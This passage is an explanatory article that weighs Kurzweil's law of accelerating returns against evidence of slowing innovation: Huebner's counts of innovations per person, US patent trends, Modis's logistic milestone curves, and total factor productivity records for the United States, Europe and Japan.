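# Evidence of slowing innovation and the thesis of accelerating returns

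## What the law of accelerating returns claims

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on early character and speech recognition systems, argues that evolutionary processes, including technology, advance exponentially and that the exponential rate itself rises. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. However, economists and researchers who study science have compiled measurements that seem to show innovation becoming slower or more expensive. Whether these measurements conflict with the law depends on which version of it is meant, because Kurzweil has stated it in stronger and weaker forms.

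### The argument

In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil recalls that he spent the 1990s gathering data on information technologies and refining mathematical models of their acceleration. He used these to develop a theory about technology and evolution in general, which he published in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The critic Edward Rothstein, speaking at an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), found this theory more startling than the book's predictions about computers. Rothstein pointed out that if Kurzweil is right, the speed of technological change does not depend on any particular material or invention.

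Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, bases his argument on feedback, in which each stage of an evolutionary process supplies more capable methods for producing the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers designed new machines on computers, which worked out many of the details automatically. Kurzweil treats this as a continuation of biological evolution. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) writes that evolution created humans, who created technology and now use it to create more technology.

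Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, accepts that exponential growth runs out of room within any single "paradigm", his word for one method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip. Rabbits that reach a new continent, for example, multiply until they exhaust the food. He describes each paradigm as an S-shaped curve of slow growth, then rapid growth, then levelling off. As one method nears its limit, pressure builds to develop another, which is often already in limited use. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and by then portable radios were already using transistors. In Kurzweil's account, successive S-curves, each faster and higher than the last, together form a continuing exponential. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is on this view the fifth paradigm of computing,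 after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

The last step in the argument is that the rate of exponential growth itself rises, because people put more money and effort into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He used a scale on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and the points curved upwards. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

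Kurzweil also gave a simple model for computing, in which V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a speed proportional to V because better computers help to design their successors. So dW/dt is proportional to W, and W grows exponentially. He then adds N, total spending on computation, which also grows exponentially, and assumes that W grows at a speed proportional to N × V. The relative growth rate of W then rises with N, which Kurzweil calls "double" exponential growth. (The closed formula in the essay contains an error. Its exponent grows with the square of time, so the growth rate rises only linearly, but the equation itself does yield a double exponential.) The curve he fitted to the historical machines implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and 1.2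 years in 2000.

That model depends heavily on the assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount to knowledge, however much people already know. If each discovery makes the next one harder to reach, the feedback weakens, and only growing expenditure sustains the curve.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known figure comes from a different quantity, the overall rate at which new paradigms replace old ones. He says this rate doubles every ten years. He concludes in the 2001 essay that the twenty-first century will bring "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress" at the pace of its opening years, compared with about 25 such years for the whole twentieth century. In the 2005 book, he repeats the twenty-thousand-year figure, lowers the twentieth-century figure to about twenty years, and puts the ratio between the two at roughly a thousand.

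If each decade is counted at the pace reached by its end, the century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460, years of progress; a continuous sum gives about 14,800. The thousandfold ratio comes from ten doublings. The exponent doesn't have to rise to produce these figures, because a rate of progress that doubles every decade is growing exponentially at a constant rate of about 7 per cent a year. The meaning of a "year of progress" is much less clear than the arithmetic. Kurzweil's evidence includes the time inventions take to spread, which was about half a century for the telephone and about a decade for the mobile phone. But the speed of adoption need not reflect how fast inventions improve or how much they matter.

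### What he said about the economy

Kurzweil applied the law to economics, calling it "fundamentally an economic theory" in a line of the 2005 book that TCS Daily (2005) quoted. In the 2001 essay, he noted that American labour productivity had grown by 1.6 per cent a year until 1994 and by 2.4 per cent after that, and had reached a rate of 5.3 per cent in one quarter of 2000. He read this as the start of the steep part of an exponential curve. He wrote that the economy "wants" to grow faster than the 3.5 per cent a year that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, then treated as safe, and he mocked pension forecasts that assumed 3.5 per cent for the next fifty years. He expected recessions to cause fluctuations, but wrote that "the underlying rate of growth will continue to double approximately every decade."

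Taken literally, that sentence implies that growth would rise from a base of 3.5 per cent to 7 per cent around 2011 and 14 per cent around 2021. The corresponding passage of the 2005 book still describes the growth rate as rising exponentially but omits the doubling time.

*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a policy institute in Washington, tests only Kurzweil's weaker claim, that growth would meet or exceed 3.5 per cent from about 2002. Between then and 2024, American output grew by more than that only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, in the recovery from the pandemic recession. Kurzweil has conceded much of this. In a passage that FAI quotes from *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he writes that "productivity growth as traditionally measured has actually slowed" since the internet revolution of the 1990s. He mainly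 blames the statistics, which he says leave out most of the value of free digital services.

### A narrow thesis and a broad one

These texts make two claims without clearly separating them. The narrow claim is that the price-performance of information technologies (how much computing, storage or bandwidth a dollar buys) improves exponentially. The broad claim is that technology as a whole, and the economy with it, advances exponentially or faster.

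Kurzweil asserts both the broad thesis, about all technology, and the narrow one, about information technology, but his detailed data mostly support the narrow one. In the 2001 essay, he writes that the law "applies to all of technology" and "can be measured with remarkable precision in information based technologies." In the 2005 book, he connects the two theses by predicting that information technology "will ultimately include the full range of economic activity and cultural endeavor." If that happened, the narrow thesis would become the broad one, but a chart of chip prices cannot establish that it will happen. Kurzweil also reports that measures of information technology typically double in about a year, while the general rate of paradigm change doubles in about ten.

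Each thesis also has a constant form, in which a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, and a rising form, in which that percentage increases.

### Four ways to grow

Most of the evidence in this dispute consists of growth rates, and people often mistake a statement about a growth rate for one about a level. The table shows four quantities that all start at 100 and grow by 20 per cent in the first period.

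| Type of growth | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Growth rate, first to fifth period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 20 each period | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 | falls from 20% to 11% |
| Exponential: adds 20% each period | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 | 249 | stays at 20% |
| Hyperbolic: the rate rises with the level | 100 | 120 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 600 | rises from 20% to 100% |
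| Logistic: flattens towards a limit of 500 | 100 | 120 | 143 | 168 | 194 | 223 | falls from 20% to 15% |

Linear growth adds a constant amount each period, while exponential growth adds a constant percentage. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage increases as the level rises, so the curve approaches infinity at a finite date, which here is period six. Kurzweil's paradigms follow a logistic curve, an S-shape that looks exponential at first, is steepest halfway to its limit, and then flattens.

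In the linear row, the level doubles while the growth rate falls by almost half, so slowing growth does not mean that technology has stopped improving. In the logistic row, the gains get larger every period, rising from 20 to 28, but the growth rate still falls. It can therefore be true both that the world adds more new technology each year than ever before and that the rate of progress is declining.

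The logistic and exponential rows differ by about 1 per cent after two periods and 3 per cent after three, and few real measurements are precise enough to separate them that early. By period 15 the exponential quantity would be 1,541 and the logistic one 446. Kurzweil warns forecasters that a short stretch of an exponential looks like a straight line. His own charts have the same difficulty, because a reader cannot tell from a rising stretch alone whether growth will reach a ceiling. He needs the argument about successive paradigms to rule the ceiling out.

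Kurzweil's double exponential would fall between the exponential row and the hyperbolic one, because its growth rate climbs with time but the quantity stays finite at every date. He writes that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and only seem infinite to unaided human observers. The name of his most famous prediction obscures this. He expects a "Singularity" by 2045, a period of change so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of the law, traces the word to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it approaches infinity.

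### What would count against it

The rising form of the narrow thesis is the easiest to test. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, extended to 2025, computing power per dollar doubles in just under eleven months. A doubling time that stayed at one year would count against this form of the thesis, even though computing power per dollar would still be growing very quickly.

Evidence against the constant form of the law would have to show that the doubling time had lengthened and stayed longer. One technique reaching its limits is not enough, because the theory predicts that this will happen. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. But his principle sets no deadline for a successor to arrive, so a defender can describe any flat stretch as a pause between paradigms. A fair test therefore has to specify in advance what will be measured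 and how long a pause is allowed.

A growth rate that declined for decades, in some measure covering all of technology or a whole economy, would be strong evidence against the broad thesis. The version in which the growth rate itself rises is even easier to refute. If an economy grew by exactly 2 per cent a year for a century, its growth would be exponential, but the claim that its growth rate doubles every ten years would be false.

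The LessWrong post *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* says that Kurzweil's book seems to cherry-pick its examples, and that plenty of technologies it doesn't mention have violated the law. As a reply there pointed out, this complaint carries little weight until someone names the technologies. But it does show that the broad thesis needs measures covering technologies that nobody selected for their fast growth, which charts of computing cannot provide.

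Economists' two standard candidate measures are labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. They use TFP as a proxy for technology and efficiency.

TFP is one of four kinds of evidence that critics cite against the law. The second is the number of important innovations divided by the population. The third is research productivity, which is the growth rate of a technology or an economy divided by the effective number of researchers who produce it. This measure bears directly on Kurzweil's model, in which better tools are supposed to keep the next advance within reach. The fourth uses citations to judge whether new papers and patents displace earlier work or merely extend it.

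## Huebner's count of innovations per person

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center in China Lake, California, had noticed that promised advances kept arriving later than forecast, and he wondered whether technology has a limit. He counted important innovations and divided them by the number of people alive. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, concluded that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 and that humanity had come 85 per cent of the way to an "economic limit", beyond which new technologies are physically possible but cost more than they are worth. His example is a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic.

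### From a chronicle to a curve

Huebner's data come from a single reference book, *The History of Science and Technology* (2004) by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, which lists 8,583 important events. He kept the 7,198 that fall after the Dark Ages and divided each year's count by world population. He calls the result the rate of innovation, in events per year per billion people. Plotted by decade, the rate climbs unevenly from the fifteenth century, dips during major wars, peaks in the decade around 1845 and declines through the twentieth century.

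Huebner compares two models. If technology has no limit, he argues, every invention gives people more to build on, so the rate per person should rise exponentially. If there is a limit, the rate should peak halfway to it and then fall towards zero, following a bell curve. He modified the Gaussian, the standard bell curve, to allow for a growing population. He assumed that more people make the curve taller and narrower, as they would if a larger population used up the possible inventions sooner.

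With P for world population in billions, t for the year, and m as shorthand for P^0.3078, his fitted equation for the rate r is:

r = 15.11 × m × exp(−0.00001732 × [m × (t − 1832)]²)

Huebner fitted the curve's four constants to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003 by least squares. The peak in 1873 is that of the fitted curve, not of the data. With a constant population the bell would peak in 1832, but population growth raises m and moves the peak later.

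For 2000, Huebner's population figure of 6.12 billion gives m = 1.746. The year 2000 is 168 years after 1832, and 1.746 × 168 is about 293. Squaring that and multiplying by 0.00001732 gives 1.49, and exp(−1.49) is 0.225. The rate is then 15.11 × 1.746 × 0.225, or 5.9 events per billion people, which is about 36 events worldwide. The table repeats the calculation for other years. Its 1873 population is interpolated between estimates for 1850 and 1900, and its 1980 and 2024 populations are rounded.

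| Year | World population (billions) | Events a year per billion people | Events a year in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 23 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.12 | 5.9 | 36 |
| 2024 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 23 |

Between 1873 and 2000, the rate per person fell to 37 per cent of its peak while population grew 4.4-fold. The world therefore produced about 60 per cent more events a year in 2000 than in 1873 (0.37 × 4.4 ≈ 1.6). The total rises as long as population grows faster, in percentage terms, than the rate falls. On Huebner's curve, the total rises until about 1980 and returns to its 1873 level by 2024.

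Huebner got the 85 per cent by adding up the curve's yearly totals over all time, past and future, and calculating the share that falls before 2004. He projected that this share would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. The curve implies about 1,300 more important events after the roughly 7,200 already on the list. The calculation does not include costs or prices, so it does not show that the limit is economic. Huebner offers another explanation, that inventors are approaching the limits of the human brain, and says that in that case inventions such as artificial intelligence might raise the rate again.

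### Would an unlimited technology raise the rate per person?

Huebner's case depends on the premise that the rate per person would keep rising if there were no limit, but his own figures are evidence against it. For comparison, he fitted an exponential to the level of technology (the running total of events) between 1453 and 1873. It grows by 0.7 per cent a year, doubling about once a century. When a running total grows exponentially, the number of new events per year grows by the same percentage, so it too would have doubled during the twentieth century. World population grew by a factor of 3.8 over that century, from 1.625 billion to 6.12 billion, so events per person would have fallen to 53 per cent of their 1900 value even with no limit. Huebner's bell curve falls to 38 per cent over the same period.

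Most of the decline that Huebner takes as a sign of a limit would therefore also have happened under his unlimited, exponential model. The peak would have come at a similar time, around 1900, when population growth overtook 0.7 per cent a year. The two models also imply similar levels of technology in 2004, 90 for the exponential and 85 for the bell curve on a scale where the limit is 100.

The total number of events per year must keep rising under the exponential but falls after 1980 under the bell curve. Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, a *New Scientist* article on the paper, put the current rate at seven events per billion people a year. With about six billion people, that is some 40 events a year, close to the bell curve's maximum. The chronicle therefore suggests that the total had levelled off by the end of the twentieth century, while the steep fall afterwards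 is an extrapolation.

Huebner also counts events without measuring their size. If each important event improved technology by the same percentage, a constant number of events a year would be enough for exponential growth, and the rate per person would still drop as population grew. A falling count conflicts with exponential progress only if the typical event has not grown enough to make up for the decline.

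### Dividing by everyone

World population is a doubtful denominator because most people have never been in a position to invent anything that a chronicler would record. Suppose that a region of one billion people produces 20 events a year, while the population elsewhere grows from one billion to five billion and produces none. The world rate drops from 10 to 3.3 events a year per billion people without anyone becoming less inventive. The abstract of *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005), a published comment, describes Huebner's finding as a decline in innovation-producing individuals as a percentage of the world's population.

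Huebner defends dividing by population as a cautious choice. World output per person rose 9.6-fold in the twentieth century, while population rose 3.8-fold, so dividing by output per person would have made the decline 2.55 times as large. Education spending per person also grew quickly, at least in the United States, where it increased sixfold between 1950 and 2002. He is right, but dividing by output or education spending would measure how much innovation the world gets for its resources, much as economists' ratio of patents to research spending does. It would not show whether innovations per person fell because inventors achieved less or because the population grew fastest where few people could invent.

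Because an invention can serve everyone once it exists, the total number of innovations each year is the better measure of how much new technology reaches a person. The rate per person is more useful for judging how hard innovation has become, provided that the share of people trying to innovate has stayed about the same.

### Is a chronicle a fair record?

Ray Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner's list of events was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. Eric Drexler, who developed some of the founding ideas of nanotechnology, made the same complaint but proposed an alternative. He suggested tracking capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport, the bandwidth of data channels and the cost of computation, and observed that some of these had followed exponential trends and some had not. Such measures avoid deciding what counts as an event, but they still require choosing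 which capabilities to track.

The charge of arbitrariness isn't decisive on its own, because lists by different compilers tend to agree. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a 2012 comparison in which Huebner's index had a correlation of 0.865 with the figures in *Human Accomplishment*, Charles Murray's survey of eminent people and achievements. Bunch and Hellemans's selection was evidently not idiosyncratic. The two lists can still share a bias, though, if historians in general remember some periods and kinds of invention better than others.

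At least two biases affect the count, and they work in opposite directions. Historians forget minor events from distant centuries, which makes the recent past look more inventive than it was. They also need time to see which new developments matter, which makes the last few decades look less inventive. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in Huebner's source. Huebner believes the book includes too many recent events. It lists 37 for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, most of which he regards as marginal improvements. But the curve gives roughly 900 events for those years, so removing every shuttle flight would lower the count by only about 4 per cent.

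John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a non-profit in California, accepted Huebner's finding but explained it differently. He thought innovation increasingly happens out of sight, inside machines and in the computing used to design and make them. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, gives Smart's example of a Model T and a Toyota Prius. A chronicle may record the automobile as one innovation, even though the technologies under the bonnets of these two cars have little in common.

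Huebner replied in Adler's article that it doesn't matter whether people or machines do the innovating, and that a development which historians of technology fail to notice is probably minor. The second claim is plausible for any single development, but much less so for a long series of small ones. A chronicle might list the integrated circuit once and omit all the later improvements that made computing thousands of times cheaper, because each was too small for an entry. But Smart's argument can be used to explain away any decline unless someone measures the hidden progress another way, such as by its effect on prices or output.

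*A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, a MetaFilter post by stbalbach (2005) summarizing Smart's review of Huebner's paper, also suggests that as technology satisfies more human needs, people may lose interest in developing it and turn to personal growth. The decline would then be real, but it would come from weaker demand and would not show that feasible inventions were running out.

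### Patents per person

Huebner used American patents as a second test. The patent office counts them exactly, and dividing them by the American population avoids the difficulty with poor countries. He found that the number of patents granted each year to US residents, per person, peaked in 1916 in a series starting in 1790. He thought the series looked more like a bell curve than an exponential, although he noted an upswing in the 1990s.

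The upswing in patents per person does not fit a bell curve with a single peak in 1916. According to Bailey, patents per person had fallen to half their peak by 1985 but had recovered to 75 per cent of it by 1999. Smart, using more recent figures, put them at 95 per cent. The St. Louis Fed's *The Innovation Puzzle* (2024) shows that American inventors received 50 per cent more patents per person in the 2000s than in the 1950s.

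The longer record of US patents per person fits a flat line better than either of Huebner's models. *The Rise of American Ingenuity*, a study of historical patent records, fits a growth rate of about 1.5 per cent a year to all patents filed at the US Patent Office since 1880. The country's population grew by about 1.4 per cent a year between 1880 and 2000, so patents and population grew at nearly the same rate.

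Yet the recovery is weak evidence for the law of accelerating returns. The St. Louis Fed calls its finding a puzzle because productivity growth fell while patents per person rose. The Adam Smith Institute adds that patent laws changed a great deal over the period, and such changes can alter the number of patents even if inventiveness stays the same. These reasons for distrusting the rise since 1985, if valid, apply equally to the earlier fall.

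One way to improve on raw counts is to weight patents by importance, which Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues did by comparing the texts of millions of American patents. They treat a patent as important if it differs from most earlier patents but resembles many later ones. The World Economic Forum's *What's next for the future of American innovation?* (2018) explains that the ratings run from 1840 to 2010 because the method needs five years of patents on either side of each patent it rates, and a fire destroyed many of the earliest records. The ratings agree well with citation counts where those exist, and they tend to be high for patents that historians consider prominent. The resulting indices rise and fall in waves.

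Huebner considered only endless exponential growth and a single bell curve, neither of which describes several waves of innovation. Kurzweil's theory predicts such waves, with one S-curve following another. A bell curve fitted during the lull between two waves would show a limit that did not exist. Huebner's source includes an earlier peak in the rate of innovation, in ancient history, after which the rate fell and later rose again. He mentions this peak and acknowledges that his curve, fitted only from 1453, does not reproduce it.

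### Modis's logistic curve

Theodore Modis, a Swiss physicist and forecaster, took a position between Huebner and Kurzweil. He agreed with Huebner that exponential change cannot last, but he didn't expect innovation to end soon. He told Adler that the rate of change was at its peak, with "ahead of us as much change as there is behind us." On this view, accumulated change follows a logistic curve that is now near its steepest point.

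Modis (2024) explains his method in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*. He used thirteen sources to compile 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil charted the same milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence of acceleration. Modis assumes that all 28 are equally important, and he defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is therefore inversely proportional to that time. A milestone followed by another after 100 years adds ten times as much complexity as one followed by another after 1,000 years.

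He then fitted a logistic curve and an exponential to the accumulated complexity, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of the calendar year. The two curves fit about equally well, except at the most recent point, which the exponential overshoots. The midpoint of the logistic curve falls at about 1990.

The curves look alike up to that date, but their forecasts are very different. On the exponential curve, the next five milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The gaps shrink by about half each time, so growth in calendar years is hyperbolic and milestones would become infinitely frequent shortly after 2021. On the logistic curve, the next two were due in 2033 and 2078. Modis saw no milestone on the scale of nuclear energy or the internet in the period and concluded that the exponential had failed. This is a fair test of that extrapolation but not of Kurzweil's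 forecast, since he expected the singularity in 2045.

The logistic forecast then missed as well. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, and it came ten years earlier than his curve had predicted. He refitted the logistic curve to 14 milestones in human history, starting with the domestication of fire. The new curve again peaks close to the present, and it places the next comparable milestone around 2050 to 2052.

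There is reason to be wary of a peak that stays close to the present each time Modis fits the curve. In a passage he reprints from an earlier essay, Modis asks whether recent milestones seem crowded only because people remember recent events better than distant ones. If so, an observer in any century would see change speeding up towards their own time. He answers that people are unlikely to forget the most important events, especially those since the Renaissance, which mainly determine the fit. But that period contains only six of his milestones, and the last has no complexity value until its successor arrives. The curve has three constants, so the forecasts depend on very few points and on Modis's judgement of which milestones to include.

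Modis and Huebner disagree less than it appears about when innovation peaked. Modis doesn't divide by population, and without that division Huebner's curve peaks around 1980, only a decade before Modis's midpoint. They still differ widely on how much is left, since Huebner's limit allows another 15 per cent and Modis expects as much change again as has already occurred.

### Counts over longer spans

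Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Andrey Korotayev, who study long-run social evolution in Moscow, cover the past 40,000 years in *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (2020). They give 2106 as a possible date for a technological singularity. They interpret this date as a zone of inflection where a long acceleration ends, and do not expect extraordinarily fast progress then.

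In an expanded version, *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022) divide history into four systems of production (hunting and gathering, crafts and farming, trade and industry, and science and cybernetics), each with six phases. They measure progress by the number of transitions between phases per unit of time. A hyperbola of the form C/(t₀ − t), where t₀ is the singularity date, fits these rates almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). The fit is less impressive than it sounds. Their theory holds that the six phases keep about the same proportions in every system. If each system is also much shorter than the one before, the rates will lie near a hyperbola almost automatically.

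*Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, a Technology Networks news report on the 2020 study, presents its conclusion as a worldwide slowdown that is under way and will continue. In the 2022 version, however, Grinin and colleagues treat any slowdown since the 1970s as a fluctuation within a long cycle, forecast a powerful new acceleration after the 2030s, and expect a lasting slowdown only from the late twenty-first century. They attribute both changes largely to the ageing of the world's population, which they think will first stimulate technology and later hold it back.

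*Inventive processes in nature* plots innovations per billion people per year in a more direct successor to Huebner's graph. The first seven points come from an online timeline of historic inventions. The last two come from patent applications, on the assumption that 2 per cent of them ever find real use. Those two points scale with the assumed percentage, so at 1 per cent they would be half as high. The comparison between recent and earlier inventiveness therefore depends on a percentage that cannot be checked against the timeline.

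### Checking the projection for 2024

Huebner projected that in 2024 the rate would fall below three events per billion people per year, the highest rate reached during the Dark Ages. The comparison is less alarming than it sounds because the population is now much larger. Fewer than 300 million people were alive for much of the early Middle Ages, so that rate meant less than one event a year, compared with about 23 in 2024. Huebner told Adler that he was not predicting a return of the Dark Ages, and he wrote in the paper that he was not trying to predict exactly when the rate would reach a particular level.

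The chronicle Huebner used ends in 2003, so it has no count for 2024. Another list would not settle the matter, because the number of "important" events depends on how strict the compiler is. One editor might find 23 for the year and another 200. Bunch and Hellemans, or someone applying their criteria, would have to recount the 1990s along with the years since, to check that the new list matches the old one where they overlap. They would also have to wait, since the importance of many 2024 developments won't be clear for decades. The 85 per cent figure is even harder to test, because a continued decline would fit a temporary lull just as well, although a surge of new events would refute it.

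Only two parts of the projection can be checked now. World population reached roughly the eight billion that the figure for 2024 requires. The American patent series, which Huebner offered as further evidence of an approaching limit, rose for years after he wrote.

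## How total factor productivity is measured and when it slowed

Huebner had to rely on a chronicler to decide which inventions were important. Economists avoid that step by treating total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that labour and capital do not explain, as a proxy for technology. Robert Solow set out how to calculate it in 1957, and economists still call it the Solow residual.

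### Solow's equation

Suppose an economy's output Y depends on its capital K (machines, buildings and software), its labour L and its level of technology A:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. If α is 0.3, then 1 per cent more capital raises output by 0.3 per cent, and 1 per cent more labour raises it by 0.7 per cent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a small change in a logarithm is approximately a growth rate. Rearranging the terms gives the growth accounting equation:

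TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

Economists cannot observe α directly, so they estimate it from capital's share of national income. In a competitive market, firms hire labour until the last hour produces just enough to cover its wage. One per cent more labour then adds output worth 1 per cent of the wage bill. If wages make up 70 per cent of income, that extra labour raises total output by 0.7 per cent.

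If output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 4 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent, and α is 0.3, then capital accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points of the growth in output and labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. TFP growth is the remaining 1.1 per cent. Labour productivity grows by 3 − 1 = 2 per cent, which is faster than TFP because capital per hour also rises. This rise, which economists call capital deepening, contributes 0.3 × (4 − 1) = 0.9 points.

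Measured TFP growth also depends on whether labour input accounts for skill. If the workforce became 0.5 per cent more skilled that year, labour input grew by 1.5 per cent, and TFP growth drops to 0.75 per cent. John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco makes this correction in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity* (2014) by giving more weight to the hours of workers whose education and experience command higher wages. He also distinguishes 15 types of capital. His basic series closely matches the official one from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with a correlation of 0.97 between their annual changes.

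### What else the residual contains

TFP includes everything that changes output without changing measured inputs. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a FRED data page for the official series, defines it to include technological change, efficiency, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources.

Reallocation can raise TFP without any invention. Suppose two firms each use 50 hours of labour, and one makes 10 units an hour while the other makes 20. Together they produce 1,500 units. If 10 hours of work move to the better firm, and output per hour at each firm stays the same, the total rises to 1,600, a productivity gain of 6.7 per cent.

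Economies of scale have a similar effect. In Fernald's model, a firm with fixed costs might have to charge 10 per cent more than its marginal cost to break even. It then gets 1.1 per cent more output from 1 per cent more of every input. If its inputs grow by 2 per cent, its output grows by 2.2 per cent, and the extra 0.2 percentage points are counted as TFP growth.

Measurement errors also end up in the residual. No agency counts the capital stock directly, so Fernald starts from an estimate for the end of 1946, adds each quarter's investment and subtracts depreciation. The depreciation rates he assumes range from about 2 per cent a year for some buildings to 46 per cent for software. He must also decide how to split the income of the self-employed, about 10 per cent of the total, between labour and capital. Mistakes in the price indices that convert sales into real output also affect measured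 TFP.

### Correcting for idle capacity

The business cycle causes the largest short-run distortion in measured TFP. During a recession, firms keep skilled workers they will need later, run fewer shifts and close some factories. The idle machines still count as capital and the underused workers' hours still count as labour, so measured TFP falls even though technology has not got worse.

Statisticians record hours per worker, but not how hard people work or how many hours each machine runs. Fernald's adjustment, which he developed with Susanto Basu and Miles Kimball, assumes that a firm facing high demand will increase hours per worker, effort and machine hours together. The three economists used annual industry data to estimate how much output rises with hours per worker, beyond what the additional hours explain. Fernald applies these estimates to quarterly hours in each industry, combines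 the industries into an index of utilisation, and subtracts its growth from TFP growth.

The correction for utilisation can be large. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page gives an annual TFP growth rate of 2.62 per cent for the last quarter of 2023. Utilisation fell at a rate of 2.37 per cent, so adjusted TFP growth was 4.99 per cent. Adjusted growth over the whole year was only 0.8 per cent, so a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

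The adjustment does not correct for scale, imperfect competition or reallocation. It also can't explain a slowdown that lasts for decades, because Fernald first filters out any movement in hours per worker that takes longer than eight years.

### The American record

In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon fitted a trend line to the annual growth rates in Fernald's series. He found that TFP growth averaged 1.3 per cent a year between 1947 and 2019, but the trend fell from around 2 per cent in the early 1950s to 0.5 per cent after 2010.

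The decline was uneven. Growth was strongest in the postwar decades, and The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) notes that nothing in recent decades has matched the long run of very strong labour productivity growth from the mid-1940s to the mid-1960s. Growth then dropped sharply in the 1970s. A chart by Fernald, reproduced by the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth (2014), shows that TFP growth collapsed and capital deepening slowed between 1948–73 and 1973–95.

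A revival began in the mid-1990s and lasted until about 2004. In 2001, Kurzweil took this acceleration for the start of the steep part of an exponential. The table gives averages for the private nonfarm economy from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity, output, and inputs*. Its first row combines the weak early 1990s with the start of the revival.

| Period | TFP growth, % a year | Labour productivity growth, % a year |
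|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 2000–07 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 2007–19 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Labour productivity growth fell by 1.2 percentage points between the last two periods. Slower TFP growth accounts for 0.7 points of the fall, and slower growth in capital and skills per hour accounts for the other 0.5. Equitable Growth's *Productivity lost?* reports Fernald's finding that both measures had already slowed before the recession and the 2008 financial crisis. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts TFP growth for 2019–25 at 1.0 per cent a year, faster than in the previous business cycle but about half the rate of the early 1950s.

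This record counts against the broad thesis of accelerating returns. Unless the statistics miss a growing share of it, progress has slowed in percentage terms since the 1950s, with one interruption of less than a decade.

### Western Europe and Japan

TFP growth slowed in other rich economies too. Philippon compares their growth in absolute amounts instead of percentages. The table shows how many points each economy's TFP gained in an average year, on a scale where American TFP in 1947 is 100.

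| Economy | Points a year, 1947–90 | Points a year, 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Euro area | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Japan | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Denmark | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Sweden | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Western Europe and Japan came out of the Second World War far behind the United States and could grow quickly by adopting methods that already existed. Some slowdown was inevitable once they had caught up. But the end of catching up can explain a fall only to the American pace, and after 1990 TFP rose by fewer points a year in both the euro area and Japan than in the United States. Euro-area TFP has been falling behind American TFP since the mid-1990s, and Philippon attributes the whole gap in output per hour to TFP, not to a lack of capital.

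In percentage terms, growth slowed in all five economies, including the three whose yearly gains held steady or increased. The American TFP index roughly doubled between 1947 and 1990, to about 199. Its gain of 2.3 points a year over that period equals growth of about 1.6 per cent a year, while the later gain of 2.7 points a year, from a higher base, equals only about 1.2 per cent.

### Constant amounts or constant percentages?

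Philippon concludes that American TFP growth has slowed only relative to the constant percentage rate that economists expected. He proposes that TFP grows linearly, rather than exponentially as standard growth models assume. On a broader measure of the American economy than Fernald's, TFP has risen each year since the war by about 2.45 per cent of its 1947 level. The growth rate therefore started at 2.45 per cent and had halved after about 40 years, when TFP had doubled.

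*Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (Lange, Pütz and Kopp, 2016) compared linear and exponential models of output per person in 18 rich countries from 1960 to 2013. The results cast doubt on exponential growth.

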